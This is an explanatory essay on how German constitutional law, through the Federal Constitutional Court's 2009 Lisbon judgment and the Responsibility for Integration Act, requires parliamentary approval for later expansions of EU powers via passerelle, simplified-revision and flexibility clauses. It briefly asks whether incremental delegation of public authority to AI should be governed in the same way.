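# Parliamentary approval of powers that expand step by step: the German responsibility for integration and its use for delegation to AI

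## How a state transfers powers to the European Union, and how they can grow afterwards

When a country joins the European Union (EU), or when the member states agree on a new EU treaty, the national parliament votes on the powers the country will transfer. Several treaty clauses then allow those powers, or the voting rules for using them, to change without a new treaty, and so without another vote like the one that approved the original transfer. German constitutional law therefore gives the institutions of the German state, above all parliament, a "responsibility for integration" (*Integrationsverantwortung*), which is a duty to keep control of how transferred powers develop.

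### The first transfer

Article 23(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, sets the conditions for transferring powers to the Union. In the English text of the Bundestag's *Articles 23 and 45, introduced by the Law amending the Basic Law*, the federation "may transfer sovereign powers by law with the consent of the Bundesrat". The Bundestag, which citizens elect, must pass the law, and the Bundesrat, made up of members of the governments of the sixteen German states (the Länder), must consent to it. If the transfer changes the content of the Basic Law, or makes such a change possible, two thirds of each chamber must agree.

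The Treaty of Lisbon, the last general overhaul of the EU treaties, went through this procedure in 2008. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009), the Bundestag approved it on 24 April with 515 of 574 votes, and the Bundesrat followed on 23 May with a two-thirds majority. Ratification is the formal act by which a state binds itself to a treaty under international law. The Federal President delayed it until the court, which rules on disputes over the Basic Law, had decided several challenges. Parliament's votes that spring covered treaties of unlimited duration.

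The Union receives competences in this way, which are legal powers to act in a given field. Under the principle of conferral, it has only the competences that its member states have given it in the treaties, so it cannot claim a new field merely because action there would be useful. The grants and their conditions are set out in the Treaty on European Union (TEU), which covers principles and institutions, and the longer Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which covers most fields of policy in detail. The member states remain "masters of the Treaties", in the phrase of the Federal Constitutional Court, and any of them may leave the Union.

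### Who votes, and by what majority

Within a field that the states have conferred on the Union, much depends on the voting rule. The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes most laws. The Council, made up of one minister from each of the 27 national governments, adopts them, usually together with the directly elected European Parliament. The European Council is a separate body in which the heads of state or government set the Union's general direction and take certain decisions about the treaties.

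In some fields the Council can act only by unanimity, so each government has a veto. A government must vote no to use it, because an abstention does not prevent unanimity. The normal rule is the qualified majority, which requires 55% of the Council's members, at least 15 of them, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four members, so three large states cannot stop a law by population alone. Böttner (2016), in *The Treaty Amendment Procedures and the Relationship between Article 31(3) TEU*, adds that the 55% rises to 72% when the Council acts without a proposal from the Commission or from the Union's High Representative for foreign affairs.

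The Council's voting rule usually depends on the legislative procedure. In the ordinary legislative procedure, the Council decides by qualified majority and the European Parliament has an equal say. In a special legislative procedure, the Council usually decides unanimously, and the European Parliament gives only an opinion or its consent.

The states can always change these arrangements through the ordinary revision procedure in Article 48 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*. A convention of parliamentarians, heads of government and the Commission normally prepares the text, a conference of governments agrees on it, and every member state must ratify it. This is the regular way to expand or reduce the Union's competences, and in Germany it brings the matter back to both chambers. The procedure is slow, and any one state can block it. The treaties contain shorter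 procedures for smaller changes.

### Simplified revision

Article 48(6) TEU allows the European Council to amend all or part of Part Three of the TFEU, which covers the Union's internal policies. The European Council must act unanimously and consult the European Parliament and the Commission first, but no convention or conference of governments has to meet. The Federal Constitutional Court counted 172 articles in Part Three, including those on the internal market and the monetary union, and thought that the German legislature could hardly foresee what changes might follow. The only substantive limit is that the decision must not increase the Union's competences.

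The decision takes effect only when the member states have approved it "in accordance with their respective constitutional requirements". The treaty therefore leaves the role of national parliaments to national constitutions, and a state would not have to hold a parliamentary vote if its constitution did not require one. The European Council has used the procedure to add a paragraph to Article 136 TFEU, so that euro states could set up the European Stability Mechanism, a rescue fund for members in financial difficulty.

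Six narrower clauses follow the same pattern, each for a single subject such as a common defence, the rights of EU citizens or the Union's own revenue. The ban on new competences does not apply to all of them.

### Passerelle clauses

A passerelle, or bridging, clause lets governments replace unanimous voting with majority voting, or a special legislative procedure with the ordinary one, without a new treaty. The general passerelle clause, Article 48(7) TEU, covers nearly every field in which the Council decides unanimously.

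The European Council first notifies all national parliaments of its plan. If any of them objects within six months, with or without giving reasons, the plan fails. The European Parliament must also consent, by a majority of all its members, not just those who vote. The European Council then decides unanimously. Böttner calls this "a sort of 'double unanimity'", because every government must agree and no parliament may object. However, governments have to hold a vote, while a parliament that is too busy, divided or badly informed to object within the six months loses its veto.

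The general clause does not apply to decisions with military or defence implications, the rules on the Union's own revenue, the regulation that sets its multiannual budget, or the flexibility clause. The last exception matters because without it governments could give up their vetoes over the one clause that supplies missing powers.

Alongside it stand special passerelle clauses for single subjects. The UK government's *European Union Bill Clause 6 Factsheet* counts six. They concern:

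- the common foreign and security policy (Article 31(3) TEU)
- family law with cross-border implications
- parts of labour law
- parts of environmental policy
- the multiannual budget
- voting within enhanced cooperation, where a group of states goes ahead without the rest

The European Council decides for foreign policy and the budget, and the Council decides for the other subjects. Both must vote unanimously. Only the family-law clause gives each national parliament a veto like the one in Article 48(7). The treaty text provides no parliamentary veto for labour law or the environment.

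It is disputed whether the national parliaments' veto also applies in foreign policy. Böttner argues that it does, because Article 31(3) has to be read together with Article 48(7). The Federal Constitutional Court treated Article 31(3) as a special clause without a veto. *Vetorecht der nationalen Parlamente bei Brückenklauseln* (2018), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, noted that the EU's Court of Justice had not yet settled the question.

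Sources also disagree on whether a passerelle decision amends the treaties. The European Parliament's *Passerelle clauses in the EU Treaties* classes it as "Treaty change of a very specific nature", while the UK government listed the six special clauses as ways to give up a veto "without having to go through treaty change". The classification matters where a constitution requires parliament to approve treaty amendments, because the government may be free to take the step alone if it counts as something less than an amendment.

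### An example: indirect taxes

Under Article 113 TFEU, the Council harmonises national rules on turnover taxes, excise duties and other indirect taxes by unanimous vote in a special legislative procedure. The Bundestag paper names indirect taxation as a field where the general passerelle clause could apply. Under the unanimity rule, Germany could block a Commission proposal for a higher minimum duty on diesel even if it were the only member state opposed.

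Now suppose that the European Council has already moved indirect taxes to majority voting. The German head of government agreed, perhaps because another state had been blocking a tax law that Germany wanted. The European Parliament consented, and no national parliament objected in time. When the diesel proposal comes back, 15 states with 65% of the population are enough to pass it. Germany votes no, but the proposal passes and the higher duty applies in Germany as it does everywhere else. Even if two other large states voted with Germany, the remaining 24 could still pass the proposal, because a blocking minority needs at least four states.

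The Union has gained no new subject, since it could already harmonise excise duties before the switch. According to HowTheyVote.eu's summary of a European Parliament resolution, *Implementation of “passerelle” clauses in the EU Treaties*, passerelle clauses can neither increase nor decrease EU competences. But Germany has lost the power to veto any later law in the field, including laws on taxes that nobody had thought of when the switch took place. Before, no new EU rule on indirect taxes could bind Germany unless a German minister, answerable to the Bundestag, had at least let it pass. Now such a rule can bind Germany even if the minister votes against it, though the Bundestag can still call the minister to account.

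The European Parliament might gain from the change, since the ordinary legislative procedure would make it an equal legislator on taxes. But Böttner points out that the European Council could also change only the voting rule. The national veto would then disappear without any parliament, national or European, gaining influence.

### The flexibility clause

Article 352 TFEU lets the Union act where the treaties give it no specific competence. It applies when action is necessary to attain one of the treaties' objectives, within the policies the treaties define, and the treaties "have not provided the necessary powers" (EUR-Lex, *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, 2016). The Council may then adopt "the appropriate measures" on a proposal from the Commission and with the European Parliament's consent. It must act unanimously, so every state keeps its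 veto. It may not use the clause for foreign policy, or to harmonise national laws where the treaties exclude harmonisation.

The treaty requires the Commission to draw national parliaments' attention to any proposal under the clause. The Commission does this through the procedure for monitoring subsidiarity, the principle that the Union should leave to the states what they can do well enough themselves. A parliament then has eight weeks to submit a reasoned opinion, and if enough parliaments do so, the proposal goes back for review. National parliaments cannot veto the measure, and it does not have to be ratified.

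Until the Treaty of Lisbon, the clause that is now Article 352 served only the objectives of the common market. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, the new wording could create a competence in almost any area the treaties cover. The text of the treaties does not change when this happens. Böttner reads the clause as a way to fill gaps in existing competences, but concedes that this may be hard to distinguish from extending them. The distinction is hard to draw because the Council can invoke Article 352 only when the states have not conferred the power it needs.

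### The competence to decide on one's own competences

The Basic Law forbids giving the EU the power to enlarge its own powers, known in German as *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. With this power, the EU could decide by itself to add school curricula to the fields it governs. Conferral would no longer limit the EU, because the states would in effect have conferred every power at once.

None of these clauses gives the Union *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the power to decide its own powers. Simplified revision under Article 48(6) cannot add competences, the passerelle clauses change only procedure, and any government can block a measure under Article 352. The Federal Constitutional Court also concluded that the Treaty of Lisbon does not grant *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. But it treated the matter as one of degree, and warned that institutions with vague or expandable powers are on a path that leads to it.

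A clause moves along that path when its wording leaves open, at the first approval, what may change later, and when EU institutions can decide on the change without ratification by the states. The flexibility clause nearly meets both conditions, because "the appropriate measures" could be almost anything within the Union's policies and the Council adopts them on its own authority. Under the general passerelle clause, a legislature can see exactly which two rules may change, but not in which fields or when.

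Unanimity seems to protect governments, since no state can lose power unless its own government agrees. But Article 23(1) of the German Basic Law requires a law for a transfer of powers, and a minister's vote in Brussels is not a law. The Federal Constitutional Court therefore held in 2009 that the government may agree to such steps only after parliament has approved them. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises a similar question. If public authority passes to AI systems through many small changes, each too minor to prompt a review, should the legislature have to approve the later steps as well as the first?

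## Why the German court requires parliament to approve each later step

The Federal Constitutional Court set this requirement on 30 June 2009, when it ruled on challenges that had delayed Germany's ratification of the Treaty of Lisbon. The challengers included 53 members of the Bundestag, the parliamentary group of the left-wing party Die Linke, and private citizens. Citizens could sue because of how the court reads Article 38 of the Basic Law, which guarantees the right to vote. Dieter Grimm, a constitutional lawyer and former judge of the court, explains in *Defending Sovereign Statehood against Transforming the European Union into a State* (2009) that, on this reading, people who elect a parliament without substantial power have lost their most fundamental democratic right, even if elections continue. Any voter can therefore complain to the court that the Bundestag has given away too much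 power.

The judges upheld the treaty and the German act approving it, but objected to the accompanying act, a second statute that parliament had passed to regulate its own part in EU affairs. The accompanying act gave the two chambers too little say over later changes, so the court barred Germany from completing ratification until a better statute was in force. Parliament passed the Responsibility for Integration Act that September, and the treaty took effect on 1 December. All eight judges agreed on the result, and seven on the reasons. Niedobitek (2009), in *The Lisbon Case of 30 June 2009*, remarks that one could equally call the approval of the treaty unconstitutional until parliament had repaired the accompanying act.

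### The argument in outline

The judgment runs to 421 paragraphs, and the reasoning about later steps is spread across several parts of it. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Where citizens do not decide for themselves, a decision is democratically legitimate only if parliament can answer to them for it (paragraph 236).
2. Parliament can answer for a transfer of powers only if the programme of integration is specific enough. It may not give the Union a blanket authorisation (paragraphs 236 to 239).
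3. Some clauses of the Treaty of Lisbon allow changes that parliament could not foresee when it approved the treaty (paragraphs 311, 318 and 326 to 328).
4. Unanimity among governments does not make up for this, and neither does a national parliament's right to object (paragraphs 318 and 319).
5. Parliament must therefore approve each use of these clauses. It may not consent in the abstract beforehand, and its silence does not count as consent (paragraphs 320, 413 and 417).

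Much of this was already in the court's 1993 judgment on the Treaty of Maastricht, which founded the European Union. According to Grimm, the new part is the set of domestic conditions that the court groups under the responsibility for integration. The judges found only that the treaty respected principles such as conferral in 1993, but in 2009 they made those principles conditions for future steps.

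### Why the approval has to come from parliament

In paragraph 246, the Federal Constitutional Court described two ways a German election can still influence policy while Germany is in the Union. Either the Bundestag keeps tasks of real political weight for itself, or the federal government, which answers to the Bundestag, has decisive influence in Brussels. Moving to majority voting weakens the government's influence.

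The court gave the European Parliament only a supporting role in filling the gap, mainly because each state has a fixed quota of seats, so votes cast in different states do not carry equal weight. *The German Constitutional Court says “Ja zu Deutschland!”* (Halberstam and Möllers, 2009) argues that this standard of equal representation undermines the court's own solution. The Bundesrat does not represent citizens equally either, yet the court treats it as a chamber of parliament and requires its consent to many of the later steps.

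The two essays in Auel and Baquero Cruz's *Karlsruhe's Europe* (2010), named after the city where the court sits, disagree on this point. Julio Baquero Cruz, a lawyer for the European Commission writing in a personal capacity, argues that the court judged the Union by an outdated idea of democracy. Deeply divided communities often share power in ways that depart from strict equality, because their members would rather stay together than have a purer system. Katrin Auel, a political scientist, defends the European Parliament as a working legislature whose groups vote mostly along left-right lines, but she accepts part of the court's argument. National parties fight European elections on domestic issues, and in an autumn 2008 survey only 26% of EU citizens knew that the next election would be in June 2009.

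The critics seem right that the court judged the European Parliament too harshly, but the argument about later steps does not depend heavily on that judgment. When Germany gives up a veto, someone has to consent on Germany's behalf, and German voters cannot hold an assembly elected in 27 states to account for that consent. A much stronger European Parliament would improve the laws passed without the veto, or at least their legitimacy, but it still would not be accountable to German voters for Germany's decision to give up the veto.

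### How specific a transfer has to be

The court did not require parliament to foresee everything when it approves a treaty. In paragraph 237, it accepted that the approving act can only outline a programme, that the Union's institutions will form a will of their own, and that they will tend to interpret their powers generously. All of this follows from taking part in integration, as the Basic Law calls on Germany to do.

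Under paragraph 239, Germany must refuse a clause that is too open or, if the clause can be read in a way compatible with the Basic Law, add safeguards in its own law. The judges thought that safeguards could make every doubtful clause in the Treaty of Lisbon acceptable, so they upheld the treaty despite criticising much of it. They also reserved the power to review whether Union acts exceed the competences conferred on the Union, and in paragraph 245 they called the responsibility for integration permanent.

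The line between an outline and a blanket authorisation is harder to draw. Halberstam and Möllers point out that the court speaks of a "modification" (*Veränderung*) of treaty law, which is less than a formal amendment. In a sense every important reinterpretation of a treaty modifies it, and parliament cannot ratify all of those. The earlier Treaty of Nice let the Council change the number of Commissioners by unanimous vote, and the court did not object. So the judges have in effect given themselves the power to decide which modifications need parliament's approval.

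The court did not consistently follow the simple test in paragraph 243, under which any change in the wording of the treaties needs a statute. It requires a statute for a measure under the flexibility clause, even though such a measure leaves the wording unchanged. It calls the use of a special passerelle clause a treaty change, yet accepts less than a statute for most of these clauses. The results seem to depend on how much of Germany's position a later decision could alter and how far parliament could have known this, which are sensible considerations but give no sharp boundary.

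### What parliament could not foresee

The Federal Constitutional Court found the approval requirement easiest to justify for simplified revision, because parliament could hardly predict the results of that procedure. In paragraph 312, it treats every decision under the procedure as a transfer of sovereign powers that needs a law, even though such a decision cannot add to the EU's competences.

Passerelle clauses are a closer case. In paragraph 317 the judges conceded that these clauses can change only two procedural rules and that majority voting had already become the normal method. The overall decline in German influence was therefore "at least generally ascertainable". In paragraph 318 they still required the loss to be foreseeable in each individual case, because only that could justify consent in advance. A member of the Bundestag voting in April 2008 could not know whether the veto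 on indirect taxes would end in 2012 or 2035, how many states would then be in the Union, or what tax proposals would be pending.

Paragraph 319 gives an example from the court's earlier case law. In 1993 the court had accepted that governments would cooperate within the Union on justice and home affairs, partly because decisions there had to be unanimous and could not apply directly in the member states. The Treaty of Lisbon moved the field into ordinary EU law, and the general passerelle clause could now remove the remaining vetoes. If parliament did not have to approve that step, the conditions on which the court had accepted the earlier treaty could disappear one by one, the last of them without a German law.

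Halberstam and Möllers disagree with the court. They write that the scope of a passerelle clause is "perfectly defined", since everyone knows what majority voting and the ordinary legislative procedure involve. They also argue that the member states could have moved all these fields to majority voting in the Treaty of Lisbon itself, and so should have the smaller power to leave that choice for later.

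This is a good objection, and the judgment does not answer it directly. A parliament that approves the largest possible loss has in some sense approved every smaller one. But voting to allow a loss later is politically different from voting for the loss itself. Had the treaty abolished all those vetoes at once, the government would have had to defend each loss in 2008, and some deputies might have refused. Deputies can easily approve an option they expect nobody to use, and the people affected when it is used may have elected a quite different parliament.

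The court has a much better case on the flexibility clause, and Halberstam and Möllers themselves call the objection to that clause perhaps the court's most plausible one. Niedobitek disagrees even here, denying that the Treaty of Lisbon widened the clause. According to him, scholars had long agreed that the old reference to the common market did not stop the Community, the Union's predecessor, from starting new policies. He thinks the new text narrowed the clause by tying it to the policies that the treaties define. The European Parliament must also now consent, where governments previously only had to consult it.

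If he is right, the judges misread the direction of the change. They could still be right about the clause, which was very broad both before and after 2009. But the timing of the new rule becomes harder to explain. In 1993 the court accepted the use of the older clause for market purposes without asking for national ratification, and the new rule requires a German law even for those uses.

Baquero Cruz gives an example of how this requirement could slow an urgent decision. On 18 May 2009, six weeks before the judgment, the Council used the older clause to raise the ceiling on loans to member states with balance-of-payments difficulties from €25 billion to €50 billion, as an emergency measure in the financial crisis. He thinks the Council would probably not have acted as quickly if the German legislature had first had to pass a law. This prediction is plausible, and the court did not discuss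 such emergencies when it dealt with the clause.

### Why unanimity and a right to object are not enough

All these steps need the German government's vote, but the court held that this vote does not protect Germany sufficiently, because ministers and heads of government "may not always sufficiently realise" how far they are giving up vetoes for future cases (paragraph 318).

This argument is rather weak on its own, since a minister has a department full of officials who know the treaties, and there is no obvious reason why the average member of the Bundestag would judge better. Grimm gives a stronger reason. Although no state can be outvoted, the decision is made by an organ of the Union, not by the member states acting as masters of the treaties. When such an organ changes the rules under which the Union acts, the Union is to that extent empowering itself. Ratification would normally involve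 the national parliaments in such a change, so if the treaty doesn't require it, German law has to make up for the loss.

The court held in paragraph 319 that the national parliaments' right to object under the general passerelle clause was not an adequate equivalent to ratification. A parliament loses that right if it does not object within six months. Under the German rule, however, the German representative may not vote for a proposal without a law approving it, so parliament's inaction blocks the proposal.

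The accompanying act further weakened the right to object by letting the Bundesrat block an objection by the Bundestag on subjects where both the federation and the Länder can legislate. In paragraph 415 the court insisted that the Bundestag must be able to object whatever the Bundesrat thinks, because the right is meant to protect the country against treaty changes that it could not foresee.

Niedobitek thinks that the German rule may conflict with the treaty. He reads the six-month procedure as a complete description of national parliaments' role, not a minimum that each country may add to. The treaties also assume that governments can act at Union level, and he finds the judgment full of mistrust towards the German government. But a government in the European Council may vote no for any reason. The court told the German government when it may vote yes, which does not change the procedure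 at Union level. Paragraph 320 of the judgment refers to a British act of 2008 that also made such decisions depend on parliamentary approval, without setting a time limit.

### No consent in advance and none by silence

Under paragraph 413, parliament could not have passed a single law in 2009 approving every future move to majority voting. The chambers may not give up their right of consent or exercise it in the abstract for drafts that do not yet exist. The court's reason is that parliament's responsibility extends beyond approving a treaty to how it is carried out afterwards.

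The ban on approving all later steps in advance follows fairly directly from the rest of the argument. Such approval would give the government the same blanket authorisation that the Bundestag may not give the Union, and the deputies would know no more about the steps than when they approved the treaty.

The court allowed the legislature to set itself a time limit, in keeping with the six months in the treaty, so that Germany does not hold up the other member states indefinitely. But the law may not treat parliament's silence at the end of that period as approval. That would reproduce the treaty's procedure in German law, and Germany could lose its veto without anyone in the Bundestag having to vote for the loss or defend it to constituents.

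German law already required the Bundestag to consent to each deployment of the armed forces abroad, and in paragraph 255 the Federal Constitutional Court held that European integration cannot remove this requirement. The court had been less demanding outside the EU. Halberstam and Möllers note that in several cases about NATO's development, it declined to create duties of parliamentary participation and instead set limits to participation. In paragraph 413, the court cites one of these decisions, among others, to support parliament's responsibility.

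The two lines of case law can be reconciled, because paragraph 236 puts particular weight on public authority that has direct binding effects within the domestic legal order. EU law often has such effects and takes precedence over German statutes, while a new NATO strategy does not bind a German court in deciding a case. It would have helped if the judges had explained this difference when they cited the older decision.

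### A statute for open clauses, a decision for named subjects

The approval the court requires depends on the type of clause. Open-ended clauses need a law passed with the Bundesrat's consent under Article 23(1) of the Basic Law, the same form parliament uses to transfer powers in the first place. If the treaty specifies the subject of a special passerelle clause sufficiently, a decision by the Bundestag is enough, without a law. The Bundesrat must then take part only where the rules on legislation require it.

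The flexibility clause and the environmental passerelle clause lie near the two ends of this scale. Under the environmental clause, the Council can move measures listed in the treaty from the special to the ordinary legislative procedure. These include measures on town planning, the management of water resources and a country's choice between energy sources. A deputy who read that list in 2008 knew which decisions might no longer be subject to a German veto and which procedure would then apply, but not whether or when the Council would make the switch. The Bundestag settles that in a later vote.

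The flexibility clause names no particular subject or measure, so she would have known very little. Parliament cannot see what it is being asked to accept until the Commission makes a proposal. Approving that proposal is much more like approving a new transfer than confirming an old one, so it makes sense that the court requires the same kind of law.

It is less clear how large a majority this law needs. Grimm reads the judgment as requiring two thirds of both chambers, the majority for amending the constitution, whenever the Council uses the flexibility clause. Paragraph 328 supports this reading because it refers to the sentence of Article 23(1) that contains this majority, but paragraph 417 mentions only the sentence about ordinary transfer laws. Baquero Cruz leaves open whether the two-thirds requirement applies always or only in some cases. This matters in practice because a governing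 coalition can usually pass an ordinary law in the Bundestag with its own votes, but would often need the opposition for a two-thirds majority.

The court also does not always set a less strict procedure for a more specific clause. It requires a full law for the passerelle clause on family law, although that clause names its subject, while a decision is enough for the one on labour law. In paragraph 414, the court explains that the family-law clause, like the general clause, gives national parliaments a right to object, and that this right cannot replace ratification. The result is odd, because the one special clause that already protects national parliaments also gets the strictest German procedure. Perhaps the subject mattered more, since in paragraph 260 the court lists family law among the matters that depend especially on a country's own traditions.

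Halberstam and Möllers conclude that the judges worked backwards from the result they wanted. The judgment lists five areas that are supposedly essential to a democratic state, among them criminal law, taxation and culture. Halberstam and Möllers say this list matches the subjects of the special passerelle clauses "perfectly". The match is loose, because the environment is one of those subjects but is not on the list. The list is open to criticism (Baquero Cruz notes that it omits monetary policy, which the euro states have handed over completely), but the five steps of the argument about later approval do not depend on it.

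Their objection is stronger for the emergency brake, which lets a single state suspend a proposal on social security or criminal law and take it to the European Council. Under paragraph 400, the German minister may use the brake only on parliament's instructions. This sets the wrong default, because inaction by parliament favours the Union. If the Bundestag cannot agree or does not take up the matter, the minister cannot use the brake and the proposal goes ahead. The court's reasoning about vetoes supports requiring approval before a minister gives one up, but it is difficult to see how it could require approval before a minister uses one.

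### Whether ministers already answer to parliament

A more basic objection is that Germany did not need these approval requirements, because its government depends on the Bundestag's confidence. Halberstam and Möllers cite Article 23(3) of the Basic Law, which they read as allowing, but not requiring, parliament to commit the government to a position in European negotiations. The article's drafters deliberately left that choice to parliament. Halberstam and Möllers argue that the court went beyond this specific rule and derived a stricter duty from the general words of Article 23(1).

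Article 23(3) requires the government to take the Bundestag's position into account, not simply to obey it, so its wording is weaker than their account suggests. But even a binding instruction would leave a problem peculiar to these clauses. In ordinary EU business, the Bundestag can press a minister who votes badly to do better next time. Accountability after the event works poorly when a minister agrees to give up a veto, because that decision removes the means of correcting it. The Bundestag can criticise or even bring down the government, but the Council will still decide by majority the following week.

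The other half of Halberstam and Möllers's objection is harder to dismiss. They think a formal duty to consent is quite unlikely to give the Bundestag more real influence, and that the Bundestag will instead have to take the blame for results the government has negotiated. In a parliamentary system the majority's main job is to support the government, so most of the deputies voting on a later step will already support the minister proposing it.

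The court recognized in paragraph 403 that a majority may prefer not to assert parliament's rights against the government it supports. It gave this explanation when it approved a new constitutional rule that lets a quarter of the Bundestag's members force an action before the EU's Court of Justice when a law infringes subsidiarity. But it gave the minority no such right over the approval of later steps. A government with a loyal majority can expect to get the decision it wants, at least where an ordinary majority is enough and the Bundesrat does not block it.

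So the duty is only a limited brake, but it does require the government to bring the matter to parliament before acting, and the majority to publicly endorse the result. The critics regard this as a burden without a benefit. For the court, it is much of the purpose of the duty, since the court refers in paragraph 413 to the chambers assuming political responsibility towards the citizens.

Some evidence suggests that legal pressure of this kind changes how parliaments behave. Auel writes that in the early decades of integration, national parliaments treated European matters as foreign policy and largely left them to governments. Later they set up committees on European affairs, obtained rights to information, and introduced rules that let them examine a proposal before the Council's final decision. She attributes this partly to the German court's 1993 judgment and the wider debate about democracy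 in the Union. This suggests the critics are too pessimistic, though better scrutiny in committees does not show that a parliament will vote against its own government on an important matter.

### Rights that parliament had not claimed

The Bundestag and the Bundesrat wrote the accompanying act themselves. As Baquero Cruz says, they were not interested in the role the court then gave them, and it is strange for judges to force powers on an elected legislature in the name of democracy, especially after both chambers had approved the treaty by very large majorities. Halberstam and Möllers think the Bundestag deliberately chose a looser arrangement when it passed the act.

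Grimm agrees that a right to act does not automatically create a duty to act. But German constitutional law contains duties that parliament cannot give up, and he traces them to 1933, when the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act and handed its legislative power to Hitler's government. The Basic Law therefore restricts how far parliament can delegate legislation, and later decisions of the court extended the restrictions. Grimm applies the same reasoning to the transfer of powers to the Union. The comparison explains why, under German law, parliament's willingness to give away its powers is not enough to justify the transfer, but it does not imply that the Union resembles a dictatorship.

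The form of the ruling supports him. The Federal Constitutional Court found that the accompanying act violated Article 38, which protects voters. It did not find a violation of the Bundestag's own rights, and it rejected the application in which Die Linke's parliamentary group asserted them. If parliament holds the power to decide on later steps only because voters entrusted it with that power, a majority of deputies cannot waive it on the voters' behalf. Some deputies also opposed waiving it, and 53 of them had gone to court.

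The argument then depends on whether the right to vote reaches that far. Readers who think Article 38 only guarantees fair elections, and lets elected members decide how to organise their work, will find the objection as strong as before. Grimm accepts the wider reading, which the court had used since at least 1993. Without that reading, a citizen would seem to have no way to challenge a parliament that gives up its powers voluntarily.

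Niedobitek thinks the court should have explained what the constitution requires and left parliament and government to arrange the rest, without making the treaty depend on the contents of an ordinary statute. In paragraph 410, the court rejected one such arrangement, a 2006 agreement between the Bundestag and the government on cooperation in EU affairs, because its legal status was unclear and its contents did not go far enough. The court did leave the legislature some freedom, for instance over time limits. But it had in mind a situation in which the government and its majority in parliament would both rather not hold a vote, and an agreement that depends on their goodwill would have been a weak safeguard against that.

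## Which approval German law demands for which step, and how it has been used

Parliament implemented the judgment by statute in less than three months. The Responsibility for Integration Act of 22 September 2009 lists the treaty clauses that had concerned the judges and sets the form of German approval each one requires. A proposal under one of these clauses is a trigger, an event that legally obliges the government to seek parliament's approval. The Bundestag's research service noted in 2018 that the legislature had followed the court's instructions very closely, and it expected the court to accept any use of a passerelle clause that complied with the Act.

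### What the Act requires for each step

The table follows the English text in the Bundestag's *Responsibility for Integration in Matters concerning the European Union*. Here, a "law" means a law under Article 23(1) of the Basic Law, and a "decision" means a simple vote of one chamber.

| Section | Step at Union level | German approval | If parliament does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Simplified revision of Part Three of the TFEU | Law, to ratify the change | The change cannot take effect |
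| 3(1) and (2) | Changes on single subjects, such as the Union's own revenue or the rights of EU citizens | Law, to ratify the change | The change cannot take effect |
| 3(3) | Common defence | Bundestag decision before the vote, law after it | Germany must vote no |
| 4 | General passerelle clause; passerelle clause on family law | Law in force before the vote | Germany must vote no |
| 5 | Passerelle clauses on foreign policy and the multiannual budget | Bundestag decision before the vote, in some fields also one by the Bundesrat | Germany must vote no |
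| 6 | Passerelle clauses on labour law, the environment and enhanced cooperation | As in section 5 | Germany must vote no |
| 7 | New areas of crime; wider powers for the European Public Prosecutor's Office; changes to the statute of the European Investment Bank | Law in force before the vote | Germany must vote no |
| 8 | Flexibility clause | Law in force before the vote | Germany must vote no |
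| 9 | Emergency brake on social security and criminal law | Bundestag decision instructing the minister to use it; in some fields the Bundesrat can also give the instruction | Nothing obliges the minister to use the brake |
| 10 | Objection to a general or family-law passerelle | Bundestag decision; outside exclusive federal powers, a decision by either chamber | No objection, but section 4 still applies |
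| 13 | All of these steps | None; the government must inform both chambers | Not applicable |

When parliament must give its approval depends on the treaties. Under these, the changes in sections 2 and 3 take effect only after each state has ratified them, so for most of these changes the Act only has to provide that Germany ratifies by law. The steps in sections 4 to 8 do not wait for ratification. They are settled once the governments have voted, and parliament could no longer stop them by withholding approval afterwards. The Act therefore requires approval before the vote.

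Section 6 of the English translation mistakenly cites Article 331 TFEU, which governs how a state joins an existing group in enhanced cooperation. The German text, reproduced in the legal database lexmea's *Integrationsverantwortungsgesetz*, cites Article 333, the passerelle clause for such groups. Anyone relying on the translation would think the Bundestag had to vote each time a state joined a group, and would miss the clause that can end a German veto.

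### A no vote by default

Without the required approval, the German representative must vote no on any step in sections 4 to 8 and may not abstain. If abstention were allowed, a government could easily avoid the rest of the scheme. An abstention does not prevent unanimity, so the government could let a veto be removed without voting for the removal, and then tell the Bundestag that it had not agreed to anything.

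The rule also requires those who want the change to find a majority, and Germany blocks the proposal until they do. Section 1 says that both chambers should decide in good time and consider the Union's deadlines, but it sets no penalty for delay, and no provision of the Act treats a missed deadline as approval.

A German no vote already defeats the proposal, so the right to object in section 10 adds protection only when a minister ignores parliament. Kiiver, in *German Participation in EU Decision‐Making after the Lisbon Case*, points out that the Council does not look into its members' domestic arrangements, so the vote of such a "rogue" minister would still be valid. The minister might lose a vote of confidence on returning home, but the decision would stand in EU law. An objection under section 10, by contrast, takes effect through the treaty itself and defeats the proposal.

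Kiiver adds that the German court might treat an unauthorised vote differently from other breaches. Since it regards some of these decisions as treaty amendments, it could hold that they do not bind Germany if the minister bypassed the legislature. Such a ruling would put Germany in open conflict with the rest of the Union, so the possibility of one is presumably more useful for deterring unauthorised votes than for remedying them.

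Parliament can approve a step only if it knows about it, so section 13 obliges the government to inform both chambers as early and as fully as possible. Within two weeks of forwarding a proposal, the government must explain what it would mean for the treaties, whether it is necessary for integration, and whether it needs a law. For the general passerelle clause, the duty to inform begins earlier, when the Council starts to prepare an initiative. If a proposal is urgent, the government must give its explanation in less than two weeks, but the approval requirement stays the same.

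### Why the choice of treaty article matters

The Act takes its categories from the treaties, so small differences in how the Union classifies a subject can change what Germany has to do. *The Commission's initiative on the passerelle clauses* (Böttner, 2020) explains where the boundaries between these categories lie at Union level. Applying the Act to those boundaries gives some odd results.

If a European energy tax mainly serves environmental policy, for example, the special passerelle clause on the environment covers a move to majority voting on it, and a Bundestag decision under section 6 could be enough. If the tax mainly serves energy policy, the Union would have to use the general passerelle clause instead, and Germany would need a law under section 4. Germany might lose the same veto over the same tax in both cases.

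Social policy has a similar split. The special clause covers protection against dismissal and the representation of workers, among other matters, but not social security, which again requires the general clause and a German law. Here, at least, the stricter form of approval applies to the more sensitive subject.

In foreign policy, the Act follows the court and treats Article 31(3) TEU as a special clause, so a Bundestag decision is enough in most cases. The Union could therefore end the national veto over many sanctions with a less demanding German approval than a change to the statute of the European Investment Bank requires.

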